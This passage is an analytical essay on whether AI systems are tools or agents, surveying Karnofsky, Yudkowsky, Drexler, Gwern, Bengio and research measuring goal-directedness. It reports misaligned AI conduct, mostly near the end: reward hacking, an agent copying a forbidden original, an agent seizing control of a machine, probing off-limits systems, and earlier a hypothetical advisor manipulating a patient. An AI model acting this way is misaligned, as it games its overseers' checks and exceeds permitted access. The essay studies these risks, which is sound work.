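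Somebody then has to judge the plan. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason for the move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted, so they would have to follow the advice on trust or ignore it.

Requiring plans that people understand is an obvious remedy, but doing this well makes the system's report an action chosen for its effect on the reader. The system has to predict how a person will react to each possible explanation and choose between explanations accordingly. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the prediction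 was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost. Scoring the system on how well things turn out instead may lead it to tell useful lies, and scoring it on the user's happiness may lead it to recommend drugs.

In a later exchange with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky added that every plan has far more effects than anyone could read about. A plan to free up computer storage might erase everyone's music, and the system would mention this in its summary only if it classed the loss as important. The system therefore needs to know what people care about to write even an honest summary, and giving it that knowledge is much of what makes an agent hard to build safely.

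Karnofsky's tool was supposed to avoid the problem with the patient by printing its plan according to a fixed rule, without choosing words for their effect. People would inspect the plan, ask about its consequences, adjust the program and carry out the plan by other means. They would automate more only after seeing many good plans. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed rule could make a superhuman plan intelligible. Karnofsky answered that he couldn't follow Google Maps' internal calculations either, but he could get the information he needed from the map on the screen.

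Both had a point. A driver can check a route by driving it, and a bad one wastes only a few minutes, but nobody can check a new drug that quickly or safely. Karnofsky's method of trial and correction works where mistakes do little harm and show up quickly. In the most valuable uses of a superhuman planner, mistakes would often do serious harm and take a long time to show up.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software behaves like Google Maps. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. People overlook this software because it doesn't communicate with them. He complained more generally of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its favourite precedent. His point about software is fair, and it slightly helps those who compare AI with cruise control, because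 society has long accepted machines that act without permission, though usually ones that can do very few things.

### Advice that gains nothing by persuading

The engineer Eric Drexler later proposed a way to remove the incentive to manipulate the user. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) distinguishes advice optimised to produce a result from advice optimised to produce a result *if somebody follows it*. Suppose treatment A is worth 10 to a patient who follows it and treatment B is worth 8. A is unpleasant, so only half of patients would follow it, while nine in ten would follow B.

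scored on results: A = 0.5 × 10 = 5, B = 0.9 × 8 = 7.2

scored on results if followed: A = 10, B = 8

The system recommends B under the first score, and it can raise that score further by frightening more patients into obeying. Under the second score it recommends A, and it gains nothing by persuasion because the score no longer depends on the probability that the patient obeys. The report of certain death would also score nothing, since it recommends no treatment.

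This answers one part of Yudkowsky's objection. It doesn't address the erased music, because a plan can score well when followed and still destroy something the score leaves out. Drexler accepted that avoiding such plans depends on how well the system assesses its options. He also expected competition to favour advisers that tell customers what they like to hear.

### Gwern's case that tools give way to agents

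Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that even a safe tool would lose out to agents, because agents will be more useful and more intelligent.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to that step's share of the total time. If a program takes one minute to propose a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it, speeding up the program can't cut the total time by more than half.

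now: 1 + 1 = 2 minutes

program ten times faster: 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 minutes

program infinitely fast: 0 + 1 = 1 minute

While the reviewer stays, the company can at most double its rate, however fast the program becomes. The company therefore gains more from removing the reviewer as the program gets faster. If the program becomes ten times faster, removing the reviewer cuts the time per decision from 1.1 minutes to 0.1, an elevenfold gain in speed. If it becomes a hundred times faster, the gain is 101-fold.

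Chess is an example of how a human reviewer's contribution can shrink. In contests where people teamed up with programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level let the program suggest moves and picked among them. Gwern says that from about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the example but think few real tasks resemble chess.

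Gwern adds that people usually want results rather than advice. A driver using a route planner, for example, wants to reach the destination without driving. He accepts that regulation, unusual cases and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the shift from tools to agents, but he expects the pressure for it to persist.

Drexler agreed about missile defence and fast trading, where a delay of seconds can lose everything. He thought strategic decisions were different. People have time to make them, the stakes are higher, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options. The people in charge could approve in advance a strategy that includes very fast responses. In the example above, a reviewer might spend ten minutes on a plan covering 100 decisions instead of a minute on each. With infinitely fast software, the batch would take ten minutes instead of 100.

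That recovers a good deal of speed, but the software now carries out 100 decisions that nobody has examined individually. By Karnofsky's definition it is an agent working under an approved plan. Drexler's reply shows how people might keep their authority in a competitive world, but the software it describes is no longer purely a tool.

### Whether agents must also be more intelligent

Gwern also argues that making choices improves a system's answers as well as its actions. Many neural networks use *attention*, which concentrates their calculation on the relevant parts of an input, and some choose how long to work on a problem before answering. Choosing which data to learn from also helps. If a program learning to tell cats from dogs has 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, it would benefit from selecting more photographs of cats.

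The gain can be very large. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails, and each test shows only whether it failed. A system that always tests the middle of the remaining range finds the answer to within a degree in ten tests, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A system that tests temperatures chosen at random would typically need more than a thousand tests for the same precision. Gwern's most famous example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional standard by studying human games and then surpassed human players by playing against itself.

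The word "action" covers very different things in these examples. Concentrating on part of a picture affects nothing outside the computer. AlphaGo played itself in simulation, and the finished program could show its preferred move to a person, who would place the stone. Developers could allow all of these choices and still have a person decide whether to act on the system's answer. The furnace tests do happen in the physical world, but Karnofsky's tool could recommend the temperature for each of the ten tests and have an engineer approve it. His proposal runs into difficulty mainly when a system must run a great many real experiments quickly, and the objection in that case is again about speed.

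Gwern replies that no sharp boundary separates a program from its surroundings. Google tests variations of its map service on users, and drivers who follow the directions change the traffic that the service then measures. He calls Google Maps a "secret agent" that pursues visits to its site and advertising revenue. This description seems to fit the company and its software together better than the route planner alone, but it does undermine Karnofsky's main example.

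He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose to only report, as a tool does, and it can do better when acting helps. In mathematical terms, adding options to a set can't make the best option worse.

A real system takes the option it estimates to be best. Suppose a report is worth 5, and an agent wrongly estimates that an action worth 3 is worth 7. It acts and does worse than a tool that could only report. Gwern's stated assumptions exclude this case, because they require the agent to have enough data to learn when not to act and a horizon long enough to make up for the losses from exploring. If acting is worth 1 a day more than advising, and the agent does 50 worth of damage while it learns, it overtakes the tool after 50 days. If one of its experiments could bankrupt the company, it may never overtake the tool.

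The proof also compares systems only on the score their designers chose. If that score is money saved, an agent that saves more by taking another department's servers beats the tool. So the proof supports the claim that agents can eventually achieve more, but not that a buyer would be wise to prefer one now. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. He expects their advantage to grow as hardware improves and tasks get harder.

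### General ability without a general agent

In Drexler's larger proposal, *comprehensive AI services*, general ability comes from many systems that each do a bounded task. In his favourite example, a translation system takes in a text, returns a translation and is finished. Wide knowledge of chemistry or history makes it a better translator without giving it plans for anything else. When somebody needs a service that doesn't exist, other services help design, test and deliver it. AI technology as a whole can then improve itself, although no single system rewrites its own code.

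Critics of general agents had imagined an agent that, when told to cure cancer, stole resources or kidnapped people for experiments. Drexler proposed dividing the work among separate systems that would model cells, propose experiments, compare requests for funding and criticise one another's conclusions. People would oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and treatment, as laws and institutions already require. Companies could still build agents for particular jobs, but he argued that an all-purpose, self-modifying agent would add nothing they couldn't get more safely from separate services.

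He conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Good services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and he thought somebody would probably build them unless others actively prevented it. Services might also interact in ways that resemble an agent nobody designed. He hoped that by then people would have capable and trustworthy systems to help with defence.

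Language models partly match what Drexler expected. A company can send one a document, receive a translation and pay for that request alone. But the same model also writes programs and plans projects, so one general system now does work that Drexler expected many specialised systems to do. When customers want to combine several services, they increasingly have an AI agent do it.

In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, instead defines tool AI as anything that lacks at least one of three properties, which are high autonomy, high generality and high capability. He warns against systems that combine all three. A bidding program in an auction is autonomous but narrow and not very capable, a small language model is general but weak and passive, and AlphaGo is extremely capable at one game. Systems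 with two of the properties are more useful and need more careful management. Cruise control is a tool under this definition, even though it acts.

Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions, and wants guarantees on whatever a system does alone. A guarantee, as he uses the word, is a numerical probability of failure with a reason to believe it. He hopes for mathematical proof of some properties, such as whether a person can shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he thinks AI could help extend the method to much longer ones.

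Aguirre answers the commercial argument by calling for limits on computing power that would keep companies from building the dangerous combination. He admits that these limits would slow medical progress. He also expects tool AI to cause serious trouble through fraud, unemployment, manipulation and help for people who want to make weapons. His answer to whether society can manage it is "a clear…maybe", and even that depends on tools staying roughly as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. The definition also has a practical difficulty. The general and highly capable systems he would build from safer components, under strict human control, would lack only autonomy, which a customer may be able to add with a short program.

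Also in 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a *Scientist AI*, which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data and estimate how probable each theory is. Another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how probable each answer is. The Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming that it is true, whereas a chatbot learns to imitate sentences.

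Bengio also suggested using the Scientist AI to check agents. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a server, and the Scientist AI estimates a 2 per cent chance of serious damage. If the company's limit is 0.1 per cent, the surrounding software would block the deletion. But a limit on single actions isn't enough. A thousand independent actions, each with a 0.05 per cent chance of serious damage, would all pass, and the chance that at least one of them caused serious damage would be about 39 per cent.

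Yudkowsky's worry about self-fulfilling predictions also applies. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money. Designers can have the system predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast, but the bank's customers want to know what will happen when they do read it. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the design, with about $30 million in donations. The design was then a research plan, and nobody had shown that a system built this way could compete with the leading models.

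### How the 2012 predictions fared

Karnofsky (2016) was among the first to lose confidence in his prediction. He announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that his view of AI risk had changed, and explained why at greater length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning also made it very hard to see how a program reached its answers. He also noticed that AI researchers who rejected Bostrom's warnings did not use the distinction he had drawn between tools and agents. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

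After chatbots arrived, Karnofsky's original prediction looked better than his retraction for a few years. ChatGPT was a general system that answered questions when users asked them. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, an online discussion from April 2023, one participant credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing this, but thought Gwern would ultimately be proved right because developers were already turning the models into agents as fast as they could.

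Another participant observed that chatbots had turned out to be good at understanding what people meant. As late as 2017, a well-known warning had described how hard it would be to make an AI fill a cauldron without flooding the room, but chatbots usually interpreted ordinary requests with common sense. This was one of the four parts that Yudkowsky had called unspecified, and developers made more progress on it than he seems to have expected. But as Krakovna had pointed out, a system that understands a request won't necessarily keep to it.

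He was closer to right about explanations. Karnofsky had imagined a program that lists possible actions with their scores, but a language model has no such list to inspect. It can write an explanation, but the same process that produces its other text produces the explanation too. Cotra's worry about rewarding explanations that merely sound convincing applies here, since, as Gwern notes, raters are easily fooled by fluent but wrong answers.

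Calculating an action remained separate from carrying it out, but this didn't keep tools from being turned into agents. Programmers can change the instruction "display it" back to "carry it out". A commenter had said in 2012 that tools can be used to build agents, and developers later did this with language models. Chatbots now often act even to answer a question, for example by searching the web and running code before they reply. Karnofsky had allowed for a few safe ways of collecting data, but AI systems now use many more.

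Gwern's economic prediction has proved the most accurate, but his expectation that agents would also be more intelligent needs some qualification. The models that first showed broad ability learned mainly by predicting text that people had already written, without being able to choose their data or try anything out. Developers then added reinforcement learning, which they used heavily for programming and other tasks whose results a computer can check.

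In TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, Aguirre said most current systems "sit there until you ask them to do something" and that companies were working towards autonomous ones. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 23 per cent of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of AI agents somewhere in the business, and another 39 per cent said it was experimenting with them. These figures suggest strong interest but fairly limited use at that date. They probably include some systems that do little on their own, because companies use the word "agent" loosely.

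The amount of review matters more to the argument than the number of agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in February 2026 that new users of its programming agent let it act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble, which is roughly what one would expect from Amdahl's law.

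Anthropic also estimated that humans were involved in some way in 73 per cent of the actions that agents took through its service for software developers, and that only 0.8 per cent of actions were irreversible. These are rough estimates, because the company was measuring its own product and used its own model to classify the actions. About half of the activity was programming, which suits light supervision unusually well because a programmer can test the result and restore the previous version. An accountant who lets an agent send payments has no such safeguard, so the figures for programming may overstate how readily other professions will give up approving each step.

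## Do tools and agents differ in kind or in degree?

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. People say that it wants the room at 20 degrees, which describes its behaviour fairly well. If that is enough to make the thermostat an agent, calling an AI system an agent tells us very little about the system.

Grace discussed a mathematical definition on which a goal-directed system maximises some utility function. This definition has the same weakness, because anyone can write down a suitable function after seeing what a system does. If a stone on a hillside scores 1 for every second it stays put and 0 for anything else, it maximises its score perfectly. A similar function fits a stopped clock. Separating agents from tools therefore requires a further condition that stones and stopped clocks fail.

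### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated the difference between tools and agents as a choice between two ways of predicting what something will do. An observer taking the *physical stance* uses the thing's construction and the laws of physics. An observer taking the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy them. On his view, describing something as having goals is justified when it helps predict what the thing will do.

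*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples from Dennett. Newton's laws describe a thrown stone better than "it wants to reach the ground" does, because that goal doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. For a game-playing program such as AlphaGo, the goal is the better description, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot, while a mechanical description of the network that proposes its moves would be mostly a huge list of numbers. The thermostat is "on the knife edge" because the mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally simple.

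Cruise control is similar to the thermostat. The description of its mechanism, "open the throttle in proportion to the error", is about as short as the description of its goal, "keep the car at 30 m/s". But the two sometimes disagree, and then the description of the mechanism is right. The simple controller from the feedback calculation settles at 27 m/s, and an observer who thought it wanted 30 would have to invent a reason, such as a desire to save fuel. With an integral term the car reaches 30, but after a hill too steep for the engine, windup carries it well past that speed. Saying that cruise control wants something is a convenient shorthand that an engineer can drop at any time.

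Nobody has a formula for an AI agent's behavior, so attributing goals to the agent may be the best way to predict what it will do, even when those predictions are unreliable. On Dennett's account, this depends partly on the observer. If engineers could understand a language model as easily as a throttle equation, they would need the intentional stance less, but the model would be just as dangerous.

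### Calculating whether a goal explains behaviour

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. In their simulation, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis covers every rule that chooses the next move from the last move and whatever is directly in front. The agent hypothesis covers triangles that take the shortest route to one of the balloons, with some errors. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then favours the one that better predicted the moves. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the results were roughly these:

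probability of those moves from an agent: 1 in 82,000

probability of those moves from a device: 1 in 77 million

odds in favour of an agent: about 940 to 1

This calculation classified triangles that ran in circles or followed the walls as almost certainly devices. It still classified a triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away as an agent, because reaching the balloon at all is hard with simple reactions.

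The answer depends on which goals the observer has listed. Orseau and colleagues remark that people may be tempted to say the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but their list included only balloons as goals. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that the method could mistake a lucky accident for agency because it looks only at what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it isn't there for that purpose.

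*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a quantity instead of sorting systems into two categories. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. Each prediction's score is the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability it gave to what happened, so a perfect prediction scores zero.

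assuming the mouse wants cheese: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

guessing at random: ln 0.5 = −0.69

goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that ignores it scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the cheese is just as useful for predicting its behaviour. The stone scores 0 because a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. To rule out goals invented to fit the behaviour, the observer names in advance the features of the world that the goal may concern, and excludes the system's own actions.

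Cruise control scores very high on this measure. Suppose that each second the car is equally likely to be too slow or too fast, and the controller either opens or eases the throttle. If it always chooses correctly, it scores 0.69 per choice, the same as the perfect mouse. A completely harmless system can therefore score high. The maximum score rises with the number of options, to 1.39 for a choice among four, so a system with more ways to act can give more evidence of pursuing a goal.

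*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too pessimistic, because two observers who name the same features and watch the same behaviour will calculate the same score. But MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a low score may only mean that the observer named the wrong features, and that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. So a single score is evidence about one goal in one setting, and a poor guide to how much of an agent a system is overall.

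### Reversing the throttle

For Kenton and colleagues, an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do, if its actions had different effects. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but a rock in a pipe would stay where it was if somebody widened the pipe.

Their own example is another mouse, this one on ice. It slides in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and in the opposite direction otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9.

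choose right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

choose left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

If the ice changes so that the mouse slides in the direction it chose only a quarter of the time, the two results swap. A mouse that has learned this, perhaps over repeated trials, will choose left to reach the cheese on the right.

We can try the same with the cruise control from the feedback calculation. The car has settled at 27 m/s, with 1,350 N of engine force. A mechanic then reverses the throttle linkage, so that each extra newton the controller commands reduces the engine force by one newton. A gust slows the car to 26 m/s, where the drag is 1,300 N and the controller commands 450 × (30 − 26) = 1,800 N.

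normal linkage: the engine gives 1,800 N, and the car speeds up

reversed linkage: the command has risen by 450 N, so the engine gives 1,350 − 450 = 900 N, and the car slows down

At 25 m/s the controller commands 2,250 N of force and the engine delivers 450 N. At 24 m/s, less than three seconds after the gust, the controller commands 2,700 N and the engine delivers none. The error has doubled from 3 m/s to 6 m/s, and the controller has made it worse at every step by applying the same formula. An integral term would only increase the command. Feedback copes with hills and headwinds because they disturb the speed without changing what the throttle does.

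Cruise control therefore fails the test. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat, which also fails because it would work the same way even if its heater started to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which would behave differently only after retraining. In their view, simple systems often owe much of their goal-directedness to the people or the training that produced them.

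A system that looks like a tool may count as an agent when the analysis includes how it was trained. Suppose a service that recommends articles is scored on the number of clicks predicted by a model of its users. Developers usually build such a model from past clicks, so if people's opinions began to respond differently to what they read, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the service may be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even if its designers scored it on predicted clicks to avoid that. Karnofsky would have called it a tool because it only displays suggestions.

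A harmless machine that passes the test is also easy to build. An engineer could add a routine that nudges the throttle once a minute and reverses the controller's formula if the speed moves the wrong way. The cruise control would then adapt to the reversed linkage and count as an agent, at least for that one change, but it would still only hold a speed. Passing the test shows that a system responds to the effects of its actions, but not how much it can respond to or by what means.

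### What AI agents do when their actions stop working

Suppose someone secretly swaps the commands for starting and stopping machines on a company's web servers. An AI agent sends the command to stop an idle machine, but the next listing shows it still running. The surrounding program includes this result in the record it returns to the model. The model may then suggest that the commands are reversed and try the other one.

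Training is over by this point, so the model's adjustable values stay the same, but its behaviour isn't fixed in the way the throttle formula is. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) explains that an agent can adapt either by keeping its experience in the text it works from or by updating the model's values. A frozen model can still do the first. Cruise control with an integral term also keeps a kind of record, the running total of its error, but it can't use that total to detect that the throttle now works backwards.

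Experiments can test whether AI agents really adapt, and the closest test to swapped commands seems to be *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026). In it, agents working through a computer terminal faced familiar tasks under changed conditions, without being told what had changed. They had to infer the change by interacting with the system and then revise their strategy. More reasoning time often helped, but not for every model. Training on altered environments improved the models' results on changes they had not seen before.

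Other experiments found agents surprisingly bad at this. *Hell or High Water* (2025) disabled functions that agents were using and explicitly told them to try a different one, but the agents could not reliably find a backup plan. Among open-weight models, larger ones did much better. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models became more likely to write a command after seeing it fail. They wrote exactly the same command in 19 per cent of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the command in the record, which made the models more likely to copy it, and the error message did little to counteract this.

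That failure looks rather like the reversed throttle, since the attempted correction repeats the mistake, but it is easier to repair. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) found that agents did better in complex, unfamiliar environments if they first explored what their actions did there. An ordinary cruise control cannot learn the effects of its actions from driving.

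Kenton and colleagues' definition classifies each system as an agent or not, but AI agents meet it on some occasions and fail on others. It is therefore more useful to measure how often a system meets it, and that rate seems to rise with the model's size, reasoning time and training. So even the definition that draws the sharpest line between tools and agents shows a difference of degree when researchers apply it to language models.

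### How fully language models pursue a goal

A system may also be able to pursue a goal well and not bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it by comparing a model's result with the best it could have managed:

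goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

Suppose a model's goal is to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15.0 cm on average, and the model's abilities should give 16.2 cm. If it manages 15.9 cm, its goal-directedness is (15.9 − 15.0) / (16.2 − 15.0) = 0.75. To estimate what a model's abilities should achieve, the researchers tested each necessary skill separately, such as judging a block's height from imprecise measurements. Because the score is relative to the model's own abilities, a weak model that does its best can score 1.

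Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 on tasks involving three to five simulated blocks. In one task, the models had to find and stack the two tallest blocks. In another, they had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third also made them build the towers while the program replaced 20 per cent of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted distracting passages from Wikipedia. A fourth combined all of these demands.

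Most models did not use their full abilities. They all took fewer measurements when judging block heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then added "However, for now, I'll proceed" and built a poor pair of towers. GPT-4o followed building instructions almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

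The models kept roughly the same order across all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about them. But it covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing a different goal, brevity, which it learned in training, rather than lacking a goal. The experiments also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these models kept inventing the program's replies.

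On this definition cruise control would presumably score 1, since it always uses its one ability fully. It would score higher than most of the language models, which again shows that goal-directedness means little by itself. Everitt and colleagues care about goal-directedness mainly because a system would need a lot of it to pursue a long-term goal by unsafe means. They also point out that following many ethical rules means being less than fully goal-directed, for example by making money but not through fraud.

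In a later experiment, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it found its way through small mazes. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Fetching a key is a very modest instrumental goal. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. A planner that fetched keys only to open doors would have left this one alone, so some of the model's behaviour was probably closer to habit.

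The researchers could also recover a rough map of the maze and parts of a plan several moves long from the model's internal activity, and the model's moves mostly agreed with both. Basic cruise control has no map or plan, only a speed, a target and perhaps a running total. This contrast is better evidence of a real difference than any behavioural score so far, but internal maps and plans also come in degrees, since the model's map was coarse and it did worse in larger mazes.

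### The separate dimensions

Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021), in *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, argue for a difference in kind. Automation, they say, does well-defined tasks by fixed rules and cannot do anything its makers did not design it for. An autopilot in an abnormal situation must hand the aircraft back to the pilot. AI-based autonomous systems, they say, have some human-like ability to learn, reason and adapt, and can produce unexpected results. But they add that these abilities vary by situation, and they count smart speakers as autonomous alongside driverless cars. It is hard to say what smart speakers and driverless cars share that a lift lacks, other than some amount of ability.

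According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), Wooldridge and Jennings already complained in 1995 that the word "agent" had no agreed definition. They separated a weak notion, which requires autonomy, timely reactions, initiative and interaction with other agents, from a strong one that adds human-like properties such as belief and intention. Cruise control has autonomy and timely reactions, but it doesn't take initiative or interact with other agents.

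Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, avoid a single line by describing agents on four dimensions. *Autonomy* is how far a system acts without human direction, and *efficacy* is how much it can affect its surroundings. *Goal complexity* concerns how elaborate its goals and plans can be, and *generality* how many different roles and tasks it can handle. A rough placing of four systems looks like this:

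| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Low: the driver steers, watches and sets the speed | Throttle only | One number | One task |
| Aircraft autopilot | Moderate: flies for hours while pilots choose modes and monitor | An aircraft's flight controls | A few numbers or a programmed course | Flying one type of aircraft |
| Robotaxi | High within its approved area and weather | One car, including anything it can hit | A destination, reached safely and legally through traffic | Driving only |
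| AI agent | Varies from approval of every step to hours alone | Whatever its software permissions allow | A goal in words, which it divides into steps | Many unrelated tasks |

The systems in this table don't fit a single ranking. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has more autonomy than an AI agent whose user approves every command, and it can kill someone directly. But it can't decide to earn money or write a program. An autopilot differs moderately from an AI agent in autonomy and far more in generality.

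Different arguments also depend on different dimensions. Bainbridge's warnings about bored supervisors depend mostly on autonomy, so they apply to all four systems to some extent. The argument from instrumental goals requires complex goals and competence in many domains, which only the AI agent comes close to having. The claim that society already trusts autonomous machines such as robotaxis is relevant to the first column, but it isn't evidence about the last two.

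### High automation with high human control

The idea of autonomy combines automation with a loss of human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, blames this on a well-known scale from 1978, on which a computer offers no help at level 1 and ignores the human at level 10, so more automation always means less human control. The engineering standard for self-driving cars is also a single scale, from no automation at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. A robotaxi that drives itself only in certain areas and weather is at level 4.

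Shneiderman, a computer scientist, treats automation and human control as two separate scales. A piano has little automation and leaves everything to the player, while an airbag is fully automatic because nobody could react in time. Mousetraps and land mines are low on both scales. He wants designers to aim high on both, as with surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise incisions. He classes the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software as excessive automation, partly because its designers believed it could not fail.

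This improves the tool view, because an AI system can then do a great deal and still serve as a tool. An agent could find savings on the servers by itself, show each change on a screen, and let an engineer reverse any of them. But while a surgeon sees at once where the instrument has gone, an engineer looking at a list of 400 changes may understand very few of them, despite having control over every one. This is another form of Yudkowsky's difficulty about judging plans. Shneiderman accepts that complex and poorly understood tasks are the hard case, and he described designs for them as still at the research frontier.

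### Whether a difference of degree can defeat the analogy

Even if tools and agents differ only in degree, a large enough change of degree can remove whatever made the autopilot safe. It therefore doesn't follow that AI is just more of what we already have, though people who defend the autopilot comparison sometimes argue that it does.

Autopilots are safe partly because engineers can check their behaviour in advance. If an autopilot has ten modes for pitch and ten for roll, a team can test all 100 combinations. Now suppose a program chooses among 100 commands at each step.

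two steps: 100² = 10,000 possible sequences

twenty steps: 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ possible sequences

The two programs differ only in the number of steps, but a computer could test every sequence of commands for the first and not for the second. The safety argument relied on being able to test them all. The second program's developers may find another way to make it safe, by limiting the commands or proving something about all the sequences at once, but they can't use the autopilot's record to show that they have succeeded.

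However, a difference in kind may not weaken an analogy. The cruise control that tests its own throttle is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, yet it is as safe as the ordinary one. People also stop checking a reliable machine whether or not it has goals. So anyone who rejects the comparison merely because AI systems are agents still has to identify something that makes autopilot and cruise control safe and that AI systems lack.

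The response to an off-switch is the best candidate for a difference in kind. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system whose decisions a person can override. In their model, an agent that knows about the override will generally take it into account when choosing its actions. Cruise control can't do this. It applies its formula whether or not the driver is about to brake, just as it does when the throttle is reversed. An AI agent that can work out that somebody has swapped two commands may also be able to work out that somebody is blocking them. How it responds depends on its goals and training.

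## Do present AI agents behave like tools?

A tool stays within its task and fails by malfunctioning. When ice blocked the speed probes on flight 447, the false readings served nobody's purpose. A tool also doesn't look for another method when its usual one fails, so cruise control won't find a different way to speed up if the throttle cable snaps. We should expect a system that pursues a goal to fail differently. It would use means that nobody asked for because they help it reach the goal, and it would switch to other means when somebody blocks them.

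A system with a lasting goal of its own would leave further evidence of it by pursuing it in unrelated tasks, continuing after its task had ended, or sacrificing the task for it. Investigators can look for this behaviour in records of what agents did and in the reasoning that models write out before they act. The written reasoning is useful but not conclusive, since the stated reason may not be what produced the action.

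### High scores without the intended work

*Specification gaming*, or reward hacking, means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The standard early example is a boat-racing program that OpenAI trained in 2016. OpenAI scored the program on the targets it hit, and it circled for points. If racing round the course earned 100 points a minute and circling a small group of reappearing targets earned 180, the program would score higher by circling.

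racing: 100 points a minute

circling: 30 × 6 = 180 points a minute

A boat-driving program that maximises points will circle for ever. Its steering works, so this isn't a malfunction in the usual sense, but the program could do nothing except drive the boat.

OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in all of today's leading language models, and describes two cases from training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not see. It got access to the original and copied it. Another had to publish a post showing a particular update time, on a site with no function for setting the time. It took full control of the machine and changed the time. Both agents received a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. When OpenAI later searched its records, it found that cheating and probing off-limits systems had both increased during training that contributed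 to one of its research models.

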